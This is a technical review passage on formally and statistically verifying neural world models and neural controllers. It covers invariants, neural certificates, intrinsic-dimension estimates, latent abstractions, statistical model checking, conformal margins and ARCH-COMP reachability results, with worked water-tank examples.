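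Property-directed methods, of which IC3 is the best known, search for an invariant by excluding states a group at a time. In the tank example, the solver might first prove that no state in the current candidate set leads to one where tank 7 is at 3.2 metres. The proof doesn't depend on the levels of the other 25 tanks, so the method can exclude every state in which tank 7 is that high. This works well when a few short conditions can separate safe states from unsafe ones.

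Such an invariant can also hold for a learned model if the real system leaves some margin for error. Suppose a network predicts each tank's next level to within 1 centimetre. The condition "at or below 2.4 metres" is no longer an invariant, because the network may predict 2.41 metres from a level of 2.4. But "below 3 metres" still is, because the network's next prediction from any such level is below 2.71 metres. A quantity that the real system conserves exactly, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum, leaves no margin. A model that adds a little energy at each step can eventually predict a swing of any height.

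### Neural networks as certificates

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to serve as the proof that a circuit has a given property, instead of searching for a proof by logic alone. One such property is that a buffer becomes full again and again. The circuit runs alongside an automaton that detects violations, and any violating run must pass through certain marked states of the automaton infinitely often. The network assigns a number to each combined state of circuit and automaton. This number must never rise, and it must fall on every step out of a marked state. Since the number has a lower limit, it can't fall forever, so no run violates the property.

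A function of this kind, called a ranking function, also resolves the false alarm in the four-cell abstraction of the tank, where a loop at cell B prevented a proof that the level eventually reaches 2 metres. Here the ranking function is the gap between the level and 2.4 metres, which halves every minute. As long as the level is below 2 metres, the gap is more than 0.4 metres and so shrinks by more than 0.2 metres a minute. The gap can't keep shrinking that fast and stay above 0.4 metres, so the level must eventually reach 2 metres.

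Giacobbe and colleagues train the network on transitions from random simulations until it satisfies both conditions on all of them. They then round its weights to fixed precision and use an SMT solver to search all possible transitions for a violation. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and train again, which was necessary for only four tasks.

Using hidden layers of just 8 and 5 neurons, Giacobbe and colleagues' neural method solved 180 of 194 hardware verification tasks, with a five-hour limit per task. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the academic model checkers nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The neural method failed on all ten tasks for a VGA design because training got stuck before satisfying the conditions, while the better commercial tool solved all ten. There is also no guarantee that a small certificate exists. In principle a large enough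 network could store a value for every state, but Giacobbe and colleagues call this impractical for all but toy cases.

These were ordinary circuits, and only the certificate was a neural network, yet checking the certificate took longer than training it in 97% of tasks. For a neural dynamics model, the solver's formula would also have to include the model, which may have thousands or millions of weights, whereas the certificate had only 13 hidden neurons. The same difficulty arises with the barrier certificates described by Samari and colleagues when the dynamics are a network.

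### Which techniques transfer

Bounded model checking and checks of invariants and certificates apply directly to trained networks because they need only a formula for the transition rule. They are limited by the size of the network a solver can handle, not by the number of states. Finding a compact invariant is less certain to succeed, since it depends on the property and on how much margin the dynamics leave.

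Decision diagrams and symmetry reduction generally need a network designed and trained for them. Symmetry reduction requires the network to use the same weights for every object of the same kind, while decision diagrams require low-precision weights and few inputs per output. Suppose a deterministic model had a 160-bit latent state, and each bit of the next state depended on only ten bits of the current one. Each bit's diagram would have at most about 1,000 nodes, so all 160 diagrams would have at most about 160,000. The diagram for the set of reachable states could still grow too large, and limiting every output to ten inputs might make the predictions much worse.

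Any model that updates the whole state at once fails to meet the precondition for partial-order reduction. The technique could help with a model of several robots that act at different times and rarely affect one another, if each robot's part of the state had its own transition function.

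## The view that learned dynamics have few real dimensions

The counts so far depend on the length of the state vector. Some researchers think they overstate the problem, because the entries often depend on one another. Suppose the water tank also has a pressure gauge at the bottom and a scale underneath. The state vector then has three entries, but the level determines the other two. A grid that divides each entry into ten intervals has 1,000 cells, but the states that can occur lie on a curve that passes through at most 28 of them.

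That curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one coordinate locates any point on it. If the states of an n-variable system lie on a surface of intrinsic dimension m, only about kᵐ of a grid's kⁿ cells contain states, and halving the cell width multiplies that number by 2ᵐ instead of 2ⁿ. This view contradicts Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer's assumption that the states fill all n dimensions.

Control engineers use the same idea in reduced-order models, which have fewer variables than the original system but are still continuous. In the procedure Samari and colleagues describe, an engineer builds the reduced model, bounds how far its behaviour can differ from the original's, and then divides the reduced model into cells. If a reduced model tracks a tank's level to within 10 centimetres, a proof that the modelled level stays below 2.9 metres shows that the real level stays below 3 metres.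 But building the model and bounding its error require precise knowledge of the dynamics, which engineers often lack.

### Estimating the number of dimensions

The two-nearest-neighbour method, introduced by Facco and colleagues in 2017, estimates intrinsic dimension from recorded states alone:

1. For each state, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the data.
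2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Sort the N ratios from smallest to largest, so that a fraction i/N of them are no larger than the i-th.
4. Plot −log(1 − i/N) against log μᵢ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate.

The method works because the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r grows as rᵈ. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within half that radius is 1/2ᵈ. The ratio μ is therefore above 2 for half of all points on a curve, a quarter on a surface, and about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions. In general, the chance that μ exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ, so plotting the negative logarithm of that chance against log x gives a line of slope d.

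The argument assumes that the data are evenly spread over each small ball. In many dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far apart, so the estimate comes out too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that this bias grows drastically with the true dimension. They also prove that the layers of an ordinary neural network can't increase the intrinsic dimension of their data. Yet published estimates usually rise over the early layers, so they can't be tracking even relative changes in the true dimension. For verification, underestimating the dimension is the dangerous error, because a model with a missing variable treats states with different futures as the same state.

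### Measurements on videos, agents and world models

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of nine physical systems from video. They trained a network to predict upcoming frames, then applied a related estimator that uses more than two neighbours to the network's latent vectors. Huang's lecture slides also give estimates made directly from the images, each with about 100,000 values.

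| System | True dimension | Estimate from images | Estimate from latent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Reaction-diffusion wave | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8.0 | 7.9 |
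| Fire | unknown | 20.1 | about 24 |

All these numbers are tiny compared with the number of pixels, which is the main evidence for this view. But rounding the latent estimates gives the correct dimension for only three of the six systems where it is known. Four other estimators gave between 2.7 and 6.3 dimensions for circular motion, and all four were too low for the elastic pendulum. A flame with 24 dimensions would still need 10²⁴ cells if each dimension were divided into ten intervals.

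Chen and colleagues then compressed the latent vectors to the estimated number of variables. They argue that this also stabilises long predictions, because errors in a larger latent space can move predictions away from realistic images, while a compressed model has no spare dimensions in which this can happen. Their proof assumes that any compressed values obtained from predicted images could also come from real images. *Physics informed discovery of state variables* calls the resulting variables unreliable because the method has no connection to physical laws. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also requires the variables to preserve the smoothness of the dynamics. Smoothness matters for finite abstractions because, without it, the states in one cell can scatter across many others in a single step.

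Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, recorded the states that trained reinforcement learning agents visited in four simulated robot tasks. Using the two-nearest-neighbour method, they estimated that these states had far fewer dimensions than the state vector, and fewer than 2*a* + 1, where *a* is the number of action variables. They also prove 2*a* + 1 as an upper bound for an idealised agent whose policy is a very wide two-layer network and which moves for a short time from a single starting state in a deterministic world. The actions push the state in *a* directions, changes in those pushes as the state moves add at most *a* more, and the unforced motion adds one. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023), gave a bound of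 *a* + 1.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the state vector, but it can still be large. For a simulated cheetah with six driven joints, the bound is 13 dimensions, and dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10¹³ cells.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested chains of 3 to 10 variables, each with one input. A freely varying input can drive such a chain from any state to any other, but under randomly drawn network policies the visited states never appeared to have more than three dimensions. This supports the low-dimensional view of typical behaviour, but a safety proof usually has to cover a whole region of starting states. If that region is a ten-dimensional box, the set of later states is also ten-dimensional, because smooth continuous-time dynamics never merge two states into one.

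*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) reports that in a test world with two true dimensions, two principal components carry nearly all the variance in the model's 64-dimensional latent space. Principal components are the straight directions along which the data vary most. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) finds roughly two-dimensional latent surfaces in three control tasks, but in a fourth, Cube, even three components can't capture the shape. The paper notes that principal components don't establish the exact intrinsic dimension. PushT, one of the first three tasks, has five coordinates, two for the pusher's position and three for the position and angle of a T-shaped block, so directions with little variance may still matter.

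The number of real dimensions isn't always small. *State of Mind* (2026) describes a world model of brain dynamics with 2,048 latent dimensions. A linear readout needs about 100 of them to recover 90% of its score on two prediction tests.

The few directions that matter at one moment may also differ from those that matter at the next. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied a world model of two moving objects whose memory holds 192 numbers. Changing the memory along just four directions altered an object's velocity in later predictions. One step later, at most 14% of the change in memory (measured by its squared size) lay in the original four directions, while between 87% and 97% lay in a four-dimensional subspace that moved with the state. A grid over the original four directions would therefore lose most of the change after one step. Chen and Liu stress that their findings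 don't imply a fixed low-dimensional state with dynamics of its own.

### A proof in a compressed space

Coordinates that don't determine their own next values can still support a sound proof if the abstraction allows for every possible next value. Reed and colleagues base their method on this principle. They know of no earlier method that gives guarantees for both the learned latent dynamics and the translation of the specification into latent space.

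They give a small example with two variables, where x becomes x + y and y becomes 0.1x − y. Suppose an encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next value of z is 1.1x, which z alone doesn't determine. If z = 1, the state could be x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, which makes the next z 0.55, or x = 1 and y = 0, which makes it 1.1. The latent dynamics are therefore set-valued, meaning that each z has a set of possible successors.

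An unrestricted encoder could give distant, unrelated states the same latent value, and their successors could then be far apart. To prevent this, Reed and colleagues use an input-convex network, whose outputs are convex functions of its inputs. They also require strictly increasing activation functions, full-rank weight matrices, and a first layer and skip connections that never merge two inputs. They prove that all the states with a given latent value then form one connected set, and so do their successors if the dynamics are continuous. In each coordinate, an interval can enclose a connected set without including large gaps.

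The training objective rewards small successor sets, accurate reconstruction and preserved distances, and includes a regulariser against collapse. Reed and colleagues tried removing 12 combinations of these terms. In five cases, the latent space collapsed to a line or a point with both random seeds, which makes an abstraction impossible.

**The error bound.** Gaussian-process regression learns a function from samples and returns a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at each point. For noise-free data, the error is at most

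σ · √(B² − d*),

where B bounds the size of the true function in a norm that penalises roughness. The term d* depends on the data, and setting it to zero is always safe, which leaves an error of at most σB.

This bound applies to ordinary functions, so Reed and colleagues turn the set-valued dynamics into an ordinary function by adding a hidden coordinate c. In the example, c could be x, which makes the next latent value 1.1c. During training, a network learns to compute c from the full state. During verification, c is unknown, so the method allows c to take every value in its range. The successor set runs from the lowest mean prediction minus the largest error to the highest mean prediction plus the largest error.

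The method builds a finite transition system by dividing the latent space into cells, with smaller ones near the boundaries of important regions. It adds a transition from one cell to another whenever the predicted successors of the first, widened by the error, touch the second. One extra state, which counts as unsafe, stands for everything outside the domain.

The unsafe region and the goal also need latent counterparts. Reed and colleagues encode 500,000 points sampled from a region, take the convex hull of the results, and expand it by a margin chosen to enclose the region's true image with high probability. They use this enlarged set for unsafe regions. For the goal, they shrink the set instead, removing every latent value that a state outside the goal might also have.

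If a cell passes the model check, every original state in the domain that the encoder maps into that cell satisfies the property, with the stated confidence. To check a particular state, one encodes it and looks up its cell. To describe all the states in a cell, Reed and colleagues search for inputs that the encoder maps into it. A trained decoder provides starting points for this search, but the proof doesn't depend on the decoder's accuracy.

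### The case studies

Reed and colleagues compressed every system to two latent dimensions. The table gives averages over five trials on a desktop computer, each followed by its standard deviation.

| Variables in the state vector | Independent variables | Time to build the abstraction | Share of latent space verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 495 ± 150 s | 99.999% |
| 6 | 3 | 1,817 ± 731 s | 100% |
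| 6, with an obstacle | 3 | 4,227 ± 4,266 s | 47 ± 11% |
| 26 | 2 | 6,239 ± 2,138 s | 48 ± 4% |

Every variable in the three-variable system affects the dynamics, so reducing it to two dimensions discards information about them. The proof still succeeds because the encoder mixes slow and fast variables, which removes the loops that made the direct data-driven grid fail.

The six-variable system adds three variables to the same system, all sines and cosines that depend on the third variable. The direct grid for this six-variable system had more cells than the latent abstraction and took 51 minutes. It showed that the system stays in its domain but gave no useful proof that the system reaches the goal.

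The method can be cautious. In the obstacle example, of the runs that started in cells the method classed as failing, only about 40% hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely.

The 26-variable example is a robot steered by a neural network towards a goal in a room with obstacles. In one run that Reed and colleagues describe, the first abstraction took 681 seconds and ten rounds of refinement took another two hours, mostly spent bounding the Gaussian process. Each model check took less than a second.

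However, the robot is a point moving in a plane among fixed obstacles, and its position determines all 24 range readings and the direction to the goal. The real state therefore has two dimensions, and the learned latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The experiment shows that the method can find these two dimensions from data and produce a guarantee without knowing the robot's dynamics or how its controller works. It doesn't test whether a system with 26 independent variables, or even six, can be compressed this far. The only examples that reduce a system below its number of independent variables go from three to two.

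Suppose an encoder keeps only the average level of the 26 separate tanks. The average is perfectly predictable, because it changes by the same formula as a single tank. But if one tank is at 3 metres and the rest are empty, the average is only 12 centimetres. The abstraction must therefore count every average above that as unsafe, so it proves almost nothing. A single variable would be enough to settle whether the tanks are safe if the encoder kept the highest level instead. A useful compression has to preserve the property being verified as well as the dynamics, and intrinsic dimension doesn't measure whether a compression preserves either of them.

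### Objections to compressed proofs

A safety proof has to cover rare states as well as typical ones. If someone puts a new box in the robot's room, the range readings may no longer match any position in the original room, and the state would then leave the two-dimensional surface. Reed and colleagues' theorem covers every state in the chosen domain, but in their experiments they used known relations between the variables to sample only physically possible combinations. They say this makes the regions less conservative, and that such relations are often easier to identify than the dynamics. The guarantee then holds only as long as those relations do. Learned world models may not satisfy them. In DreamerV3, for example, every combination of categorical values has a positive probability at every step.

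Chaos and contact also make compression less useful. The chaotic doubling map has only one variable but needs about 1,400 cells for ten readings. Contacts can make the next state jump, and so can obstacle edges, because the robot's range readings jump when a beam slips past one. These jumps break the assumption of continuous dynamics. Reed and colleagues say the hidden coordinate c lets them enclose both sides of a jump in one connected set. This is sound but conservative, and the boundaries of the regions they couldn't verify correspond to such jumps. They suggest that other kernels, or a separate Gaussian process for each smooth region, might do better.

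The region mapping is also weak because it relies on random samples. Reed and colleagues note that deterministic methods exist but are much less efficient. Their formula for the safety margin also seems too optimistic when many variables are independent. For example, if an encoder keeps two coordinates of a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1, the true image is a disc of radius 1. But 500,000 points sampled uniformly from the ball typically reach only about 0.8 from the disc's centre, because most of the ball's volume lies where any two given coordinates are small. The formula gives a margin of less than 0.001, although the samples miss about the outer 0.2 of the disc's radius. The robot example probably avoids this problem because its physically possible states vary in only two dimensions.

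Finally, the error bound requires a value for B, which finite samples from an unknown system cannot determine. Reed and colleagues reply that B follows from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the function can change, and that sampling can estimate this constant. But sampling can miss the place where the function is steepest, and the error bound then fails without warning. They also use a kernel that strictly covers only very smooth functions, on the grounds that such functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But a very close approximation to a function with sharp bends can have a very large B, and the error bound grows in proportion to B. A trained world model has an advantage over a physical system because its weights give a guaranteed, though often very loose, limit on how fast its output can change.

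## The view that sampling can replace exhaustive checking

Statistical model checking runs a simulator many times, records whether each run violates the property, and uses the fraction that do to estimate the probability of a violation. It needs neither a grid nor a low-dimensional state. A neural world model is already a simulator, and a run of 100 steps takes 100 passes through the network, whether the network has a thousand possible states or, like DreamFormer, 10⁹⁶. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) says the method avoids state explosion but needs infeasibly many samples when the event is rare.

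### How many runs are enough

Suppose each of N independent runs violates the property with unknown probability p, and a fraction p̂ of them do so. The Okamoto–Hoeffding bound limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To derive it, take any λ > 0. The chance that p̂ exceeds p by at least ε is at most e^(−λNε) times the average value of e^(λN(p̂ − p)). Each run contributes a factor of at most e^(λ²/8) to that average, because its outcome is either 0 or 1. The product is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, which gives the factor of 2. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives

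N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the formula gives 18,445 runs, regardless of the number of states. Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million only raises this to about 72,500, but reducing ε by a factor of ten multiplies the number of runs by 100.

An error of one percentage point is too large for a system that must almost never fail. A different calculation applies when no failures occur during testing. A system that fails with probability p completes N runs without failure with probability (1 − p)^N. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, N must be large enough that a system failing that often would pass at most 5% of the time, which takes about 3 million runs without failure. At one second per run, that is 35 days on one machine or 50 minutes on a thousand. If even one run fails, the test no longer shows that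 p is below the limit, and a system that fails once in two million runs, half as often as allowed, would have at least one failure in 78% of such tests.

Measuring a small probability takes even more runs than bounding it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of the ordinary estimate of a probability p from N runs as (1 − p)/(pN). For a failure rate of one in a million, a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 million full runs.

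### Stopping early and making failures more common

Sequential tests save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the failure probability is at most 1% or at least 2%, with a 5% chance of error either way. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, a score starts at zero, rises by ln(0.99/0.98), or 0.0102, after each clean run, and falls by ln 2, or 0.69, after each failure. The test accepts the system if the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the score reaches −2.94. A system that never fails passes after 291 runs, while one that fails 1% of the time takes about 850 on average. The test usually rejects a system that fails 10% of the time after about 50 runs. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 1,550 in every case. But sequential tests save little on a one-in-a-million claim, because even a perfect system must complete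 about 3 million clean runs.

Rare-event methods can save far more. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then gives each one a smaller weight. Suppose a water tank at its resting level of 2.4 metres falls below 10 centimetres within five minutes only if the pump jams every minute. With a jam probability of 1/20, the level falls that low about once in 3.2 million runs. If the simulator uses a jam probability of 1/2 instead, it happens once in 32 runs. Each of the five jams is then ten times too likely, so weighting every failure by 10⁻⁵ restores the correct average. About 3,100 runs give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 320 million for ordinary sampling.

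What to change is obvious in this example, but usually not in a learned simulator. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) looks for failures in the latent space of an invertible generative network, and tests this method on simulated autonomous racing and aircraft ground-collision avoidance. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an error bound for a finite number of weighted samples.

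Importance splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities unchanged. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version that divides the path to failure into levels, such as successively lower water levels. It starts M runs, saves the state of each run that reaches the first level, starts M new runs from the saved states, and repeats this up to the last level. Multiplying the fractions of runs that succeed at each stage gives an estimate of the failure probability. If six stages each have a success probability of 1/10, the failure probability is one in a million. Under ideal independence, estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 partial runs in total, compared with 100 million full runs for direct simulation.

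The saving depends strongly on the choice of levels, as *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out. It disappears if failures come without warning. World models make the restarts easy, because a program can copy a latent state and continue from it. But a latent vector has no obvious quantity that, like the water level, shows how close a run is to failure.

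*StressDream* (2026) steers video world models towards failures described in text, which ordinary generation often misses. This can show that a failure is possible, but the share of steered videos that contain it doesn't estimate how often it would occur.

### Neural policies in a known world

In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) applied sampling to neural networks that choose the actions in a Markov decision process. Once the network has fixed the action in every state, only the outcomes of those actions are random, so ordinary statistical model checking applies. The checker only has to query the network, so it doesn't matter how hard the weights are to analyse.

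The benchmark, Racetrack, is a simplified driving task on a grid. A car has a position and a velocity, and one of nine actions changes the velocity at each step. The road is slippery, so each action has a 20% chance of failing. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The checker used the settings from the first example above, an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence.

The results showed weaknesses that were not visible in the training scores. On one map, 20,000 extra training episodes slightly improved the average score, but in one area near the start, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 25%. On two of the three maps, even the best policies crashed more than half the time when started from large parts of the track.

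The group later refined one map until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed for each starting cell hardly increased, and the computing time per cell grew only in proportion to the map's width, because the runs became longer. This is good evidence that the number of states doesn't itself determine the computing time. However, the group wanted a separate estimate for every starting cell, with the car at rest, and the scaling experiments took 158,377 processing hours in total. If an engineer needs a separate guarantee for every region of starting states, the number of guarantees again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

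*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method also requires a formal, executable model of the task. In Racetrack, the policy was learned, but the game's rules were known exactly.

### Policies in a learned world

Robotics researchers now run policies inside learned video models to estimate how often the policies succeed. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) lets the policy react to generated images and uses a vision-language model to score the resulting video. Jeon and Ye report a correlation of 0.989 with real-world results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replays the recorded actions of six policies, each in the same 90 sessions, and has GPT-5 judge the generated videos. The estimated success rates correlate with the real ones at 0.983.

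A high correlation is enough to rank policies but doesn't make the estimates safe to rely on. If a world model overstated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be perfect. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds the estimates useful for ranking, though they don't always match real success rates. One cause of error is what *ProWorld* (2026) calls interaction hallucination, in which the robot misses an object but the generated video shows it lifting the object.

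*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models specifically on failures. On a two-armed manipulation benchmark, the models' estimates of how often policies fail through bad planning or bad execution were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The researchers also moved, turned or resized objects until a policy's success rate dropped in the reference simulator. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of these tests. Drawing more samples from such a model would make its estimates more precise but would not correct these errors.

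Real trials can correct the simulator's error. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a small number of trials both in reality and in simulation, then add the average difference between the real and simulated results to the average of a much larger set of simulations. If the policy succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials but in 80 of the matching simulations, the correction is −10 percentage points, so a success rate of 82% over 10,000 further simulations becomes an estimate of 72%. The resulting confidence interval holds for the real system even if the simulator is biased.

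With physics-based simulators, this reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%. The reduction is modest because the number of paired trials limits the correction's precision. Even if simulation and reality agreed in every pair, it would take about 3 million pairs to show that they disagree less than once in a million.

### Safety margins from measured errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. Suppose a network predicts the level in the water tank, and an engineer measures its errors on 99 transitions not used in training. If a new error is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. If the 90th smallest error is 2 centimetres, the engineer can add a margin of 2 centimetres to the next prediction. The method requires no assumption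 about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

A guarantee over T steps with total failure probability δ allows each step a failure probability of δ/T. A 90% guarantee over ten steps therefore requires each step to be 99% reliable, so the margin is the largest of the 99 measured errors. For eleven steps, 99 errors are too few to give a finite margin. In general, the engineer needs at least T/δ − 1 measured errors, which is about 10 million for ten steps and a total failure probability of one in a million.

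*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to control simulated robots from camera images. In the safety tests, its world model compresses each image into 5 to 12 numbers and adds the change in each number since the previous image, so the planner works with 10 to 24 variables. Conformal prediction supplies an ellipsoid around each predicted state. The planner computes a tube, a set of possible states for each future step, and chooses actions that keep the whole tube inside the region a learned classifier labels safe. The classifier also has a conformal margin, and a further constraint keeps the tube close to the calibration data.

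Their theorem states that the real latent states stay inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, if the errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The tubes also rely on a linear approximation of the network, whose error has no separate term in the theorem.

Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three tasks, each with 35 random starts and goals. An arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump.

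| Task | Variables | Steps per plan | Allowed miscoverage | Safe runs with tubes | Safe runs without tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 10 | 5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 24 | 10 | 10% | 94% | 31% |
| Rope | 24 | 10 | 40% | 100% | 69% |

The tubes clearly help in the cube and rope tasks, but 35 runs without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 8.2%. For the rope, even if the 40% applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance that the tube holds. Each plan is also short, covering half a second for the cube and rope at the training data's 20 steps per second. The planner replans after every step, so the guarantee for one plan doesn't cover a whole task.

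Exchangeability is the most doubtful assumption. The calibration data come from the same expert runs as the training data, and Nath and colleagues argue that the planner meets similar transitions. But a planner that optimises actions through a learned model may favour those whose results the model predicts too optimistically. *When World Models Lie* (2026) responds to such changes by comparing predictions with observations during operation and widening the margin when errors grow. This controls how often the margin fails over time, but the margin can still be too small when an error first appears.

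A conformal margin can also make a system too cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) covers filters that replace a proposed action with a backup if the proposed action's danger score is too high. Conformal calibration limits the probability of accepting an unsafe action to δ for any latent representation, but a poor representation makes the filter refuse many safe actions. This excess caution is measured by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If 30% of the safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of safe transitions to catch every unsafe one in the data.

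In the navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels did better than both a world model trained with added safety labels and a classifier on top of an unchanged world model. Calibrating the filter to a miss rate of δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded unsafe transitions, which is 99 for a rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million.

### Sampling the starts and proving the rest

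Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, sample only the starting states. For each one, a reachability tool checks every image that a generative network can produce for the states along the way, including all the variations in lighting and surroundings that it has learned. If a fraction v of N sampled starts pass, the probability of safety from a random start is at least

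v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

with confidence 1 − δ.

They used 2,000 starts, so the subtracted term is 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even if every start passed, the formula would guarantee only 97% safety, while the zero-failure calculation would give 99.85% from the same data.

This guarantee is stronger than Nath and colleagues' in one respect, because it covers the worst-case appearance instead of a typical one. But it requires known equations of motion and a generator that can closely match every real image. The generated images were also greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels.

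### Which safety claims a statistical bound can support

A statistical bound can support the claim that a given policy, starting from a given distribution of states, has less than some probability of failing within T steps. This suits questions such as how often a warehouse robot drops a parcel. If conditions change so that some runs become up to 1,000 times as likely, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to one in a thousand. If new kinds of situations occur, the bound does not cover them.

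The bound also fails if an adversary or optimiser chooses the actions. Suppose a system fails only after one particular sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices. Random choices produce that sequence about once in a million runs, but an attacker who knows it can produce it every time. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) extends the method to models with choices and opponents, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues this work. Hartmanns and Klauck compare randomly sampled strategies, learned strategies and exhaustive checking in *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*. But the worst sampled strategy may not be the worst possible one. Without further assumptions, ruling out a worse strategy means testing every action in every state that could matter,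 so the amount of work again depends on the number of states.

No finite number of runs can prove that a failure is impossible, or that a system with a small chance of failure at each step will stay safe forever. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million steps is 63%.

For a learned world model, the horizon matters even more because prediction errors accumulate. If one prediction in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the chance of at least one such error in 100 steps is nearly 10%. A policy that fails once in a million runs of the model could therefore fail in almost 10% of real runs. Keeping this extra risk to one in a million would require that no more than one prediction in 100 million be seriously wrong. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million real transitions without a serious error.

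## What has been verified with neural controllers and known physics: the ARCH-COMP record, 2019 to 2026

Reachability tools compute a set that encloses every state the system can reach from one starting set, so they need neither a grid nor random samples. Since 2019, the yearly ARCH-COMP competition has recorded how well this works when a neural network controls the system.

ARCH-COMP is part of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, and one of its categories covers neural closed-loop systems. Each benchmark consists of equations for the physical system (the plant), a trained feedforward network that controls it, a small box of starting states, a time limit and a requirement. At fixed intervals, the network reads the state and chooses a control input, which stays constant until the next reading. A tool can prove that the requirement holds for every start in the box, find a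 run that violates it, or return "unknown". In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the event as a friendly competition meant to show what existing tools can do rather than to rank them.

### How the enclosure is computed, and why it swells

For each control period, a tool computes a set containing every input the network could output from the current set of states, then a set containing every state the physics could produce from those states and inputs. The set of states at the end of the period becomes the starting set for the next one.

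Suppose a controller reads the level x in a water tank once a minute and adds u = 0.5(2 − x) metres of water, so the next level is x + u = 0.5x + 1. If the level starts between 1 and 2 metres, u lies between 0 and 0.5. A tool that adds the two ranges gets a next level between 1 and 2.5 metres. The real range is 1.5 to 2 metres, because adding the ranges ignores the fact that high levels go with small inputs. The width of the real range halves every minute while the width of the computed range grows by half, so after ten minutes the real range is 1 millimetre wide and the computed range is 58 metres wide.

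Tools can keep most of this information by bounding the input with functions of the state instead of fixed numbers. If the bounds are within 1 centimetre of the network's true output on either side, the new width is half the old one plus 2 centimetres, so the width settles at 4 centimetres.

But the bounds become looser as the set gets larger, because a straight line fits a curve less well over a longer interval. For a smooth curve, the gap grows roughly with the square of the width. If each step changes a width of w metres to w/2 + w²/2, an enclosure 0.9 metres wide shrinks at every step, while one 1.1 metres wide reaches 39 metres after eight steps. Cutting the wider set into two halves of 0.55 metres and following each separately prevents this growth. Most of the tools split sets this way, but splitting each of n variables into k pieces requires kⁿ separate calculations.

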